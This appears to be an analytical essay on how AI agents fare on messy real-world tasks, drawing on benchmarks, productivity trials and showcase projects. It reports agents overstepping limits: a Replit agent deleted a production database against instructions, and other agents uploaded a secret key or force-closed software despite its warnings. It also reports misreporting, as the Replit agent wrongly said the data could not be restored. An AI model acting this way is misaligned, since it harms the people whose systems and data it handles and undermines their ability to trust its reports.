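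The records show how these failures happen, but the scores are weak evidence of how much the changes hurt performance. Only ten of the benchmark's 108 tasks have facts that change during the work. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 received 45% to 46% partial credit on those ten, compared with about 49% on the whole benchmark. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### A clock that keeps running

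*Gaia2*, a benchmark from Meta (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), measures the effect of slowness more directly. It simulates a smartphone with 12 apps and a clock that keeps running while the model generates its output. In one scenario, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

OpenAI's GPT-5 got better at ordinary multi-step tasks when it reasoned for longer, but worse at tasks with deadlines:

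| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Ordinary multi-step tasks | Tasks with deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

The researchers then repeated the deadline tasks without counting the time the models took to generate responses. GPT-5's success rate at high effort rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Only the timing changed between the two runs, but GPT-5 still failed about two-thirds of the tasks, so slowness was only part of the problem. Some tasks also required several actions at almost the same moment, and the scaffold allowed only one at a time.

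The evidence on unexpected changes is weaker. For example, if a friend replies with a new time for a house viewing, the agent has to update the calendar. GPT-5 at high effort succeeded on 40.4% of tasks with such changes, 29 points below its score on ordinary ones. But the two sets contain different tasks, so those with changes may be harder for other reasons. The scaffold also helped the agents by showing the model important notifications before each step, whereas an agent fixing the sales report would have to think of checking the database again.

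Froger and colleagues also added random tool failures and irrelevant events, such as spam, to 160 existing scenarios. GPT-5 scored 35.4% on these, compared with an average of 48.2% across the five ordinary categories. Sonnet 4 scored 27.7%, compared with 37.6%. If the 160 scenarios are a fair sample of the full set, the noise reduced both models' scores by about a quarter. Comparing the same 160 scenarios with and without the noise would be more reliable.

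### Live websites

Websites change between runs as well as during them, which suggests that agents should do worse on live sites than on frozen copies. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) is sometimes taken as evidence for this. It tested web agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites and found success rates far below those reported on an older benchmark, WebVoyager. Most of the recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

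But WebVoyager also uses live websites, so live sites can't explain the drop. Harder tasks, a wider range of sites and stricter judging are more likely causes. The study is good evidence that earlier scores were too optimistic, but it doesn't measure the effect of a changing web.

Later in 2025, the highest success rate on the same tasks among 22 evaluations in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 42.3%. That figure doesn't isolate the effect either, because the agent might also have failed many of the tasks on a frozen copy.

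*OSWorld 2.0* hosts its own versions of services such as email and banking, which avoids layouts that change, blocks on automated visitors, and account histories that nobody can reproduce. Researchers could find out how much those obstacles matter by running the same agent on a live site and on a copy saved that day.

### Money and other things that run out

When a resource is limited, a mistake reduces what the agent can do next. Suppose a shop has $500 in cash and can earn 10% a week on whatever it invests in stock. After ten weeks it has about $1,300. If the agent spends $300 in the first week on goods that nobody buys, the remaining $200 grows to about $520, which leaves the shop with nearly $780 less than it would have had.

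*Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, puts an agent in charge of a vending machine. Agents' performance often got worse over long runs. Each job is very simple, so the decline must come from doing many of them in succession.

The simulation doesn't separate a shortage of money from loss of focus. An agent that forgets a delivery and an agent that can't afford one may both end up with an empty machine. Researchers could distinguish the two causes by replacing the cash lost to a bad purchase in half the runs. If those runs recovered, the shortage was the problem.

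*AutoVend* (2026), which presents a related benchmark, reports that the latest version, Vending-Bench 2, covers a simulated year and that several agents compete in its Arena, each with one machine. *AutoVend* cautions that a final outcome reveals little about why an agent did well or badly, so it also tracks performance at individual sites and over time.

In Project Vend, a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small, real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold some goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. A second phase went better, but Anthropic had changed both the model and its tools, so it's unclear how much each change helped.

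Agents can also run out of disk space. In one *OSWorld 2.0* run, an agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB left but still downloaded 372 MB of audio files for a mixing task. The disk filled up, which could have crashed the system.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

With a reliable check, five attempts that each have a 30% chance of being right succeed 83% of the time, but only if a failed attempt does no harm. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and d is the chance that it causes permanent damage, the chance of eventual success can't exceed:

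p ÷ (p + d)

If d is 10%, the limit is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75%, however many attempts the agent makes. Its chance of success within five attempts falls from 83% to 69%. If d is 5%, the limit rises to 86%. After enough attempts, reducing d improves the agent's chance of success more than further attempts would.

In the best-known case, from July 2025, a software investor named Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit when the agent deleted his production database, the live copy that holds real records. He had told it not to make changes. The agent also told him, wrongly, that the data couldn't be restored. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that whether a mistake lasts can depend as much on the system the agent works in as on the agent.

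*EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the business software company ServiceNow, has 1,150 tasks set in a simulated company. Thirty are impossible, for example because a policy forbids the action or a necessary tool is missing. On these tasks, an agent has to refuse without leaving unwanted changes in the company's databases. The best model, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, did this 53.9% of the time.

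With only 30 tasks, that figure has a margin of error of about 18 points. Even at the top of the range, the model would fail more than a quarter of the time. The test shows that agents often don't stop when they should, but it can't show whether permanent consequences make them fail more, because it had no version where agents could undo their actions.

Restoring a backup doesn't repair every kind of damage. In another *OSWorld 2.0* run, an agent uploaded a project to the code-hosting service GitLab along with a file containing a secret access key. The owner can cancel the key but can't take back copies others have already made.

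Agents also did little to fix their own mistakes. Recovery and repair made up less than 7% of activity for each model analysed. In one run, an agent repeatedly forced the office program LibreOffice to close and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

### When one rule breaks another

Even when every action is reversible, requirements can conflict. Suppose the sales office has three rules for its monthly report:

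1. Every line must cover at least five customers, to protect their privacy.
2. The report must have at least three lines.
3. Customers who returned everything don't count.

The draft has lines for North (5 customers), East (8) and South (10). The first two rules hold, so the agent ticks them off and applies the third. Two of North's customers returned everything, and removing them leaves three, which breaks rule 1. The agent could merge North with East to make a line of 11, but then the report has only two lines and breaks rule 2. It also needs to split South into its two branches, which have five customers each. The lines then cover 11, 5 and 5 customers, and all three rules hold.

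An agent that checks each rule once will submit a report with a three-customer line. Starting with rule 3 isn't enough, because merging North and East still breaks rule 2. The agent has to recheck all the rules after each change and notice that South can be split.

Company policies create the same problem. In one task from Malay and colleagues, the agent attaches a help article to a customer's case and has to label how the article was used. Policy requires the label "suggested" if an automated search found the article. The agent had found it that way but labelled it "resolution". The correct label depended on how the agent had done an earlier step, so the agent couldn't work it out from the customer's request alone.

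### Plans and divided work

In the original study, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score, 37.4%. A low score doesn't show that interacting rules are to blame, but the researchers also varied how agents approached the same tasks. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three areas:

| How Sonnet 4.5 worked | Customer service | IT services | Human resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a separate plan | 16.7% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
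| With a plan it had written | 27.4% | 22.2% | 30.4% |
| With its plan split among sub-agents | 16.2% | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| With a human expert's plan | 55.7% | 33.3% | 56.5% |

The human plans made a large difference, and three weaker models also gained 14 to 35 points from them. The comparison is controlled, but it doesn't isolate the effect of interacting rules, because the plans set out the steps, their order and the policy behind each one, which left the agent much less to work out. Choosing the right tool doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since adding up to 15 irrelevant tools left Sonnet 4.5's average score almost unchanged.

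Splitting the plan among sub-agents removed all of the plan's benefit in customer service and human resources, and about half of it in IT services. Malay and colleagues attribute this to steps that depend on the results of earlier steps. That is plausible, though sub-agents can also lose information when they hand over work. The explanation would be more convincing if splitting a plan did much less harm on tasks with independent steps.

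### When the customer holds the controls

Requirements can also interact across systems that different parties control. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the customer-service benchmark that Advani used to study false reports of success. In its telecoms tasks, the agent can change the company's records, but only the simulated customer can change settings on the phone. Picture messages may fail because mobile data isn't working, which may be because the phone is in airplane mode. The agent has to find the right order of repairs and talk the customer through some of them.

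The researchers compared this arrangement with one in which the agent controlled everything. The success rate was lower when control was shared, by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. However, the agent working alone also received a ticket that summarised the problem and stated what would count as success, so some of the difference may come from clearer instructions.

Whatever the cause, the best models have largely overcome this difficulty on the benchmark. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom* is 99.1%, so the 2025 results are no longer a good indication of what agents can do on these tasks. But the benchmark selects its 114 telecoms tasks from combinations of a small set of faults, so the high score doesn't prove that agents can guide real customers through unfamiliar problems.

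Agents have improved more slowly at following company policies. In July 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published its own version of ServiceNow's test. Claude Fable 5 led with 51% (*EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA*, 2026). It was still first, with 51.1%, in a later update of the *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* that also included GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What partial credit hides

The sales report with a three-customer line meets only two of its three rules, so the office can't publish it. A grader that gives partial credit would still award it 67%, while a grader that requires all three would award zero.

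Fable 5 passed 79% of the individual checks in the July test but only 51% of the tasks. In one task, an agent has to prepare a shared folder for auditors and mark two technical incidents as resolved. If it marks them as closed instead, or adds a fifth file to a folder that should have four, it scores zero for the task.

The two figures also imply that, if every task had the same number of checks, Fable 5 would have passed about 57% of the checks on the tasks it failed. Many of its failures were therefore probably more than half right. How useful that work is depends on whether someone can find and fix the remaining errors.

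*OSWorld 2.0* reports scores for both partial credit and full completion, and its tasks average about 27 checkpoints each. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% partial credit but fully completed only 20.6% of tasks. Epoch AI's chart uses the full-completion score, which counts a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint.

Newer results are higher, but they come from different versions of the test. The figures for Sai and Fable 5.1 are from Steel.dev, a website that tracks agent benchmarks:

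| System | Tasks fully completed | Partial credit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | All 108 tasks, June version |
| Simular's Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Reported by Simular, which helped create the benchmark |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Reported by Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | Reported by OpenAI, on an offline subset |

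Astra's 72.6% is partial credit on a subset of the tasks, while Opus 4.8's 20.6% is the share of all 108 tasks that it finished, so the gap doesn't show that success more than tripled. The closest figure for Opus 4.8 is its 54.8% partial credit, but that comes from a different set of tasks. A fairer comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7% in the same kind of test, according to OpenAI. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75, which should help when facts change during the work.

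Astra's partial credit doesn't show how many tasks it finished. Sai earned slightly more partial credit than Astra and completed 28% of tasks. In the June results, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both earned about 49% partial credit, but GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks and Opus 4.7 completed 18.2%. Fable 5.1's score of 41.7%, about double Opus 4.8's, is the strongest sign that agents are finishing more of this work, but some of the increase may come from Anthropic's changes to the tasks and grading.

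## How do agents do on whole jobs?

To fix the sales report, an agent has to work out what the manager wants, find the right program, repair it without a test and finish before six o'clock. Experiments that vary one difficulty at a time can't show how often it would overcome all of them. Since 2025, several groups have studied complete professional tasks instead. Most tidied the work first, so their scores are hard to interpret without knowing what they removed.

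### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of 240 projects that professionals had already finished, most of them for paying clients. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues bought most of the projects from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Each project includes a brief, input files and the professional's result, such as a product animation, a set of architectural drawings, a browser game or a logo. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

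Three evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority vote. The agent's work passed if it met the brief as well as the professional's did and a reasonable client would have accepted it.

In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent was Manus, which passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). GPT-5 passed 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 0.8%. Manus's six projects were cheaper than average, worth a total of $1,720 out of $143,991 for the whole set.

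Many of the failures were basic. About 46% of submissions were poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. Some videos lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, and one house looked different from one picture to the next. The successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges will mostly agree when nearly everything fails. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree about 94% of the time. It is more reassuring that the researchers rechecked every pass. They also regraded 50 random submissions and found no good work that the evaluators had wrongly rejected.

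Mazeika and colleagues removed a lot of mess from the projects. They excluded work that involved talking to the client, working in a team, using the client's live systems or waiting months to see results. They also made sure the brief and files contained everything the job needed, and told agents not to ask questions. But they made the benchmark harder by leaving out content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many of those projects. The 2.5% therefore doesn't apply to freelance work as a whole.

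### Office tasks with the context supplied

OpenAI's GDPval gave a much more favourable result at almost the same time. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and its main scores come from 220 of those tasks. The experts who wrote the tasks averaged 14 years of experience, and a typical task would take an expert about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation compared the unlabelled results, spending more than an hour on each comparison.

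In a study by Patwardhan and colleagues, graders judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work to be as good as or better than the human expert's. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they hadn't followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting.

GDPval's tasks are also cleaner than real office work. The prompt supplies the full context, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened the prompt. The benchmark leaves out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. The agent gets the request once and hands in its work, so it never has to adapt to a manager changing the request.

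The launch scores cover seven models that are now at least a year old. OpenAI claims that its newer GPT-6 Astra is state of the art on professional work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports results for newer models on 122 professional workflows whose outcomes a program can check. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of them and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. The tasks and grading differ from GDPval's, so these figures don't update its 47.6%, but they show that current models still fail more than half of one demanding set of professional tasks.

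### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The gap between 2.5% and 47.6% can't come mainly from the choice of models, because both tests included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the gap to the content and context of the tasks.

The gap between GDPval and RLI results probably has less to do with the context agents were given than with the work itself. GDPval's prompts include advice on how to approach the job, which an RLI brief may lack. But the RLI projects also came with all the necessary information, so missing facts can't be why agents failed nearly all of them.

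GDPval and RLI differ much more in the kind of work they include. GDPval has many documents, spreadsheets and slides, while RLI has a lot of animation, 3D modelling and architecture. To check a 3D model, an agent has to open it in the right program, turn it around and notice what looks wrong. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check their own work and fix mistakes, especially in projects of this kind.

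RLI also requires agents to deliver everything the client bought. One project calls for three bathroom designs with pictures and material samples, six furniture layouts, plans for the lighting, floors and electrical equipment, and a clean tracing of the original floor plan. The chances of getting each part right multiply, as they do with the gaps in HiL-Bench's tasks. If the parts were independent, an agent with a 70% chance of doing each of ten parts acceptably would deliver the whole project about 3% of the time.

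Neither benchmark covers everything a worker does. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect agents to become more useful in practice as scores on both improve. But they say the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean agents could take over a whole profession.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

By July 2026, the best RLI score had risen sixfold, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The project counts in this table are calculated from the percentages.

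| Agent | Projects passed | Share of 240 | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | Its own product, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% | Claude Cowork |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% | Codex, with a reviewing agent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% | Claude Code, with a reviewing agent |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | Claude Code, with a reviewing agent |

The Decoder gives Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, an earlier figure based on 218 of the projects.

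Better models explain only part of the rise. In 2025, an agent spent an average of $2.34 on each project, and one scaffold stopped it after an hour by default. The three newest models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a graphics processor when they needed one, and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety found this loop especially useful but doesn't report how many additional projects passed because of it. Running a 2025 model in the new setup would separate the effect of better models from the effect of the setup.

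The Center also tried to calculate time horizons from the results but couldn't. METR's curve assumes that longer tasks are harder, but in this mixture of work, agents passed long projects at least as often as short ones. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing a short piece of music.

A low pass rate can still save time. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a routine in which an expert lets the agent try, checks the result and does the job alone if it isn't good enough. If p is the chance that the result is usable, r the time the check takes and T the time the job takes a person, one attempt saves time on average when:

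p > r ÷ T

If checking an agent's work on a seven-hour GDPval task takes one hour, using the agent saves time only if its pass rate is above 14%. A 47.6% pass rate would cut the expected time from 7 hours to about 4.7. For RLI's median project of 11.5 hours, the threshold with a one-hour check is about 9%. Manus fell well below that, while Fable 5 exceeds it but saves only about 50 minutes. These estimates ignore the agent's fee and any usable parts of rejected work, and they assume that the expert spots every bad result.

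### Sixteen developers on their own code

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial that directly measured how long 16 experienced developers took on 246 tasks in their own mature projects. The trial randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

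The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but it made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

METR did much less to clean up these tasks than benchmark designers do. The developers chose live issues themselves and had to describe each one in advance, but nobody gathered files or wrote a special test. The trial measured developers using AI tools, not agents working alone. Like METR's maintainers, these developers knew their code well, which left AI less time to save.

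In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took part along with 47 new ones, and together they worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
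| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include no change. METR considers even the central estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

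Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would save 5 minutes on each of eight tasks and 50 minutes on each of the other two. That is 23% of the total time. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 8%.

For this reason, METR thinks its new figures probably understate the benefit. It believes developers were getting more of a speed-up from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The 19% slowdown is still a valid finding about 16 people using the tools of early 2025, but it no longer describes well how AI affects developers' speed, and METR has no reliable number to replace it. The gap between developers' believed and measured speed is still a good reason to distrust self-reported gains.

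Saving time on one task may also create work elsewhere. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual developers got more done, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than their output. The data are observational, so AI may not have caused all of these changes. METR's trials would have missed such effects because they timed single tasks.

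### Two research questions, two rejections

Research is harder to turn into a task, because part of the job is deciding what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data going into a model for tables have changed in character. Claude had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and the open web to write a paper on each. The original papers' authors then graded Claude's papers, acting as conference reviewers.

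The agents did all the engineering. They repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

Both agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but gave up on them too soon. The agent on the personas paper planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based mostly on artificial data, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called it "a huge leap" to draw this conclusion from a few failed attempts.

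The agents fell short despite repeated feedback. A reviewing agent read draft after draft, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with better data. They could have afforded to start again, since both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Review therefore helps only if the agent can tell which objections are fatal. Kirgis and colleagues caution that their AI reviewer may reject everything, because it was never given a good paper.

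Kirgis and colleagues did some of the hardest work in advance by giving the agents a question that experts already considered worth asking, along with a fixed budget and the conference's review form. In other ways the task was harder than real research. The agents had days, while the authors had months, and the agents had to produce a paper even if they had nothing to report.

Two questions are a very small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. A second run on the tables question, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, had many of the same faults. The agent did find real data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

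### OpenAI's own research work

A month later, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue, so this is a lower standard than the one Kirgis and colleagues set, and both findings can be true.

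OpenAI's figures come from the daily work of its research staff, so nobody cleaned up the tasks for a benchmark. Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 on both short and long tasks. But someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents had succeeded on 70% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 35% without help.

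An intervention could be anything from correcting one line to rescuing a failing job, so the figure doesn't show how much work people had to do. Staff also chose which jobs to give to agents, and presumably kept back some that they expected agents to do badly.

As Fortune (2026) notes, OpenAI judged the milestone by its own metrics. It used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Those are probably the messier tasks, so excluding them likely makes agents look better. No outside group has published a check of the classifier's decisions.

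Companies' own output figures are even more open to interpretation. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. He assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

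### Helpers, scaffolds and judges

These studies allowed very different amounts of human help. The RLI and GDPval agents had none and, unlike a freelancer, couldn't ask a client to clarify the request. OpenAI's agents had researchers who could step in at any time. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but offered no ideas. An agent's success rate when working alone is a poor guide to how useful it is with an expert's help, and vice versa.

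A weak scaffold can make a capable model look worse, sometimes for trivial reasons. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 first produced for GDPval contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues then used a general prompt to instruct GPT-5 to check its work and look at its files as images. The squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points, but 64% of its slide files still had serious formatting errors, down from 86%.

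The judges often knew whose work they were grading. RLI's evaluators could see which result came from an AI, and they had been warned in training about common AI faults. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the authors who did the grading also knew, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. GDPval removed the labels, but Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and Claude often wrote in the first person. Such knowledge could lower a borderline score, but it is unlikely to explain why a client would reject an eight-second video.

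An automated judge wouldn't solve the problem. The Center for AI Safety built one for RLI and adjusted it until it matched human decisions on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture of a bathroom with an image generator instead of producing it from the 3D model the client had asked for. To catch that, a judge has to open the 3D model and look at it, which agents still do badly.

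## Why do demonstrations and benchmarks leave the difficulties out?

A company trying to sell its agent to the sales office would almost certainly demonstrate it on the clean version of the monthly report. The agent would get the right file and the error message, and the test would pass a few minutes later. Such a demonstration follows a happy path, a sequence of steps in which every input is as expected and nothing goes wrong. Researchers who build benchmarks also tend to choose clean tasks, but for different reasons.

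### The presenter's choice

A presenter with ten minutes can show an agent repairing the report, but explaining finance's refund rules and why the agent had trouble choosing among three copies of the program would take most of that time. Without the explanation, the audience may not notice that the agent has handled something difficult, though everyone will see it if the agent fails.

Suppose a clean task succeeds 95% of the time and a success is worth 1 to the presenter. A messy task succeeds 60% of the time and is worth 2, because it is more impressive. A failure costs F in either case. The expected values are:

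clean: 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × F

messy: 0.60 × 2 − 0.40 × F

If a failure does no harm (F = 0), the messy task has the higher expected value, 1.20 compared with 0.95 for the clean task. But the messy demonstration fails eight times as often, so its expected value drops much faster as F rises. The two are equal when F is 0.25 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.71, and above that the clean task is the better choice. If the harm from a public failure is five times the value of a clean success (F = 5), the clean task has an expected value of 0.70 and the messy one −0.80.

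Success on the messy task is worth 2 only if the audience can tell that the task was harder. If success looks the same on both tasks, it is worth 1 on either, and the clean task is the better choice regardless of the penalty for failure.

When a demonstration is recorded, the presenter can throw away failed takes. An agent that succeeds at a task 60% of the time has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent takes. A recorded demonstration can therefore be more ambitious than a live one, but it tells viewers less about how often the agent succeeds.

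### Why buyers don't assume the worst

Buyers know that sellers choose what to show, so they might treat anything missing from a demonstration as a bad sign. Two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, explain when buyers should do this.

Suppose four agents succeed on 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of messy tasks, and each seller knows its own agent's figure and can prove it. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 50%, for every agent. The sellers of the two best agents therefore gain by publishing. Buyers then assume 30% for the other two, so the seller of the 40% agent publishes as well. Only the seller of the 20% agent stays silent, and buyers correctly assume 20% for it.

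This reasoning depends on conditions that often don't hold in the market for agents. Buyers must be sure that the seller has the information, but a seller may never have measured how well its agent does on messy work. If half the sellers of each kind of agent have no figures, buyers can't tell whether a silent seller has no figures or is hiding them. Sellers who know that their agents succeed 20% or 40% of the time can then stay silent, because the average agent with no published figure succeeds about 43% of the time.

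Buyers can infer that a seller who publishes no results on messy work has the worst agent only if good results would be cheap to prove and believable, and if buyers agree on what counts as better. A success rate on messy work is hard to trust because it depends on which tasks were tested, and the seller can pick them. Buyers may also need different things. If one agent is good with scattered files and another with vague requests, there is no single ranking of the two.

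Finally, buyers must notice that something is missing. A sales manager watching the test pass would have to think of the nightly corrections and the programmer who left. Someone who has never given an agent this kind of work may well not think of them, and a seller with a mediocre agent gains from every buyer who assumes it will work as well as it did in the demonstration.

### Why benchmark builders choose clean tasks

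Benchmark builders would have reason to prefer clean tasks even if they had nothing to sell, partly because clean tasks are easier to grade. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. GDPval's experts needed an hour or more for each comparison. At that rate, one person would have needed more than ten years of full-time work to grade the leaderboard's runs by hand.

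Benchmark builders also need results they can repeat. If the finance team changes its refund rule between two models' runs, their scores may differ for reasons unrelated to the models. Keeping the rule the same makes the comparison fair, but it also makes the task cleaner and less like real work. Builders make a similar tradeoff when they have an expert gather an agent's files or, as with SWE-bench Verified, have reviewers screen out unclear problems.

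Human timings also take many hours to collect. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts by skilled people, totaling 2,529 hours. In HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so each usable timing required about two attempts.

This helps explain why METR gives the cost of timing people as one reason that few of its tasks punish single mistakes. At the success rate above, getting three usable timings of an eight-hour task takes about 47 hours of paid work, if failed attempts last as long as successful ones. If one slip could ruin an attempt and this halved the success rate, the same three timings would take about 94 hours.

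### A C compiler in two weeks

In early 2026, Anthropic and Cursor each published a showcase far larger than any ten-minute demonstration. Both released the code, so outsiders could check the claims.

Anthropic's demonstration was a compiler for the programming language C. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write it in Rust. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, for just under $20,000. He reports that the compiler can build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

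The agents worked without supervision, but they had an unusually clear goal. Carlini asked for a compiler compatible with GCC, a widely used free compiler, that could build Linux. He specified some of the design and left the details to the agents. He put most of his effort into their environment, especially the tests. He found high-quality test suites, wrote scripts that built well-known programs, and added new tests when he saw Claude making new kinds of mistakes. He writes that the verifier had to be nearly perfect, or Claude would "solve the wrong problem".

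Tests were not enough when the agents tried to compile Linux. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini then wrote a check that compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel broke, the check switched some of the selected files back to GCC to narrow down the fault, so each agent could work on a different bug. The agents on the Bun port could likewise consult a working version of the program, but the sales office has no correct copy to compare with its broken one.

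Carlini disclosed many of the compiler's faults. It can't produce compact enough code for one early step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, so it uses GCC for that step. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, and he used GCC's to make the demonstration video. The compiler can't build every project, and new features often broke old ones. He tried hard to fix several of the limitations but didn't fully succeed.

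Outsiders confirmed some of this and found more. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), one developer's test, found that the compiler handled all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without an error, but the kernel then failed to link, with about 40,800 errors. Carlini had reported a kernel that boots, so the two builds may have used different settings or compiler versions.

The same developer used the compiler to build SQLite, a widely used database program. The result gave correct answers but took 2 hours and 6 minutes on a test that GCC's unoptimised version finished in 10.3 seconds. That is 737 times slower, but a single query took about 98% of the time, and without it the slowdown would have been roughly tenfold. Carlini had warned that the compiler's output was less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations off. But in *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran tested a different program and found that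 the compiler's output ran 12% faster than GCC's unoptimised output. Neither test alone is a good guide to how fast programs built with the compiler usually run.

The most embarrassing fault was much simpler. Within hours of the release, someone reported that the example in the compiler's own instructions, a program that prints "Hello world", did not compile on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux. The compiler looked for two standard files in the wrong places. Carlini's list of limitations doesn't include this fault, and he may not have known about it.

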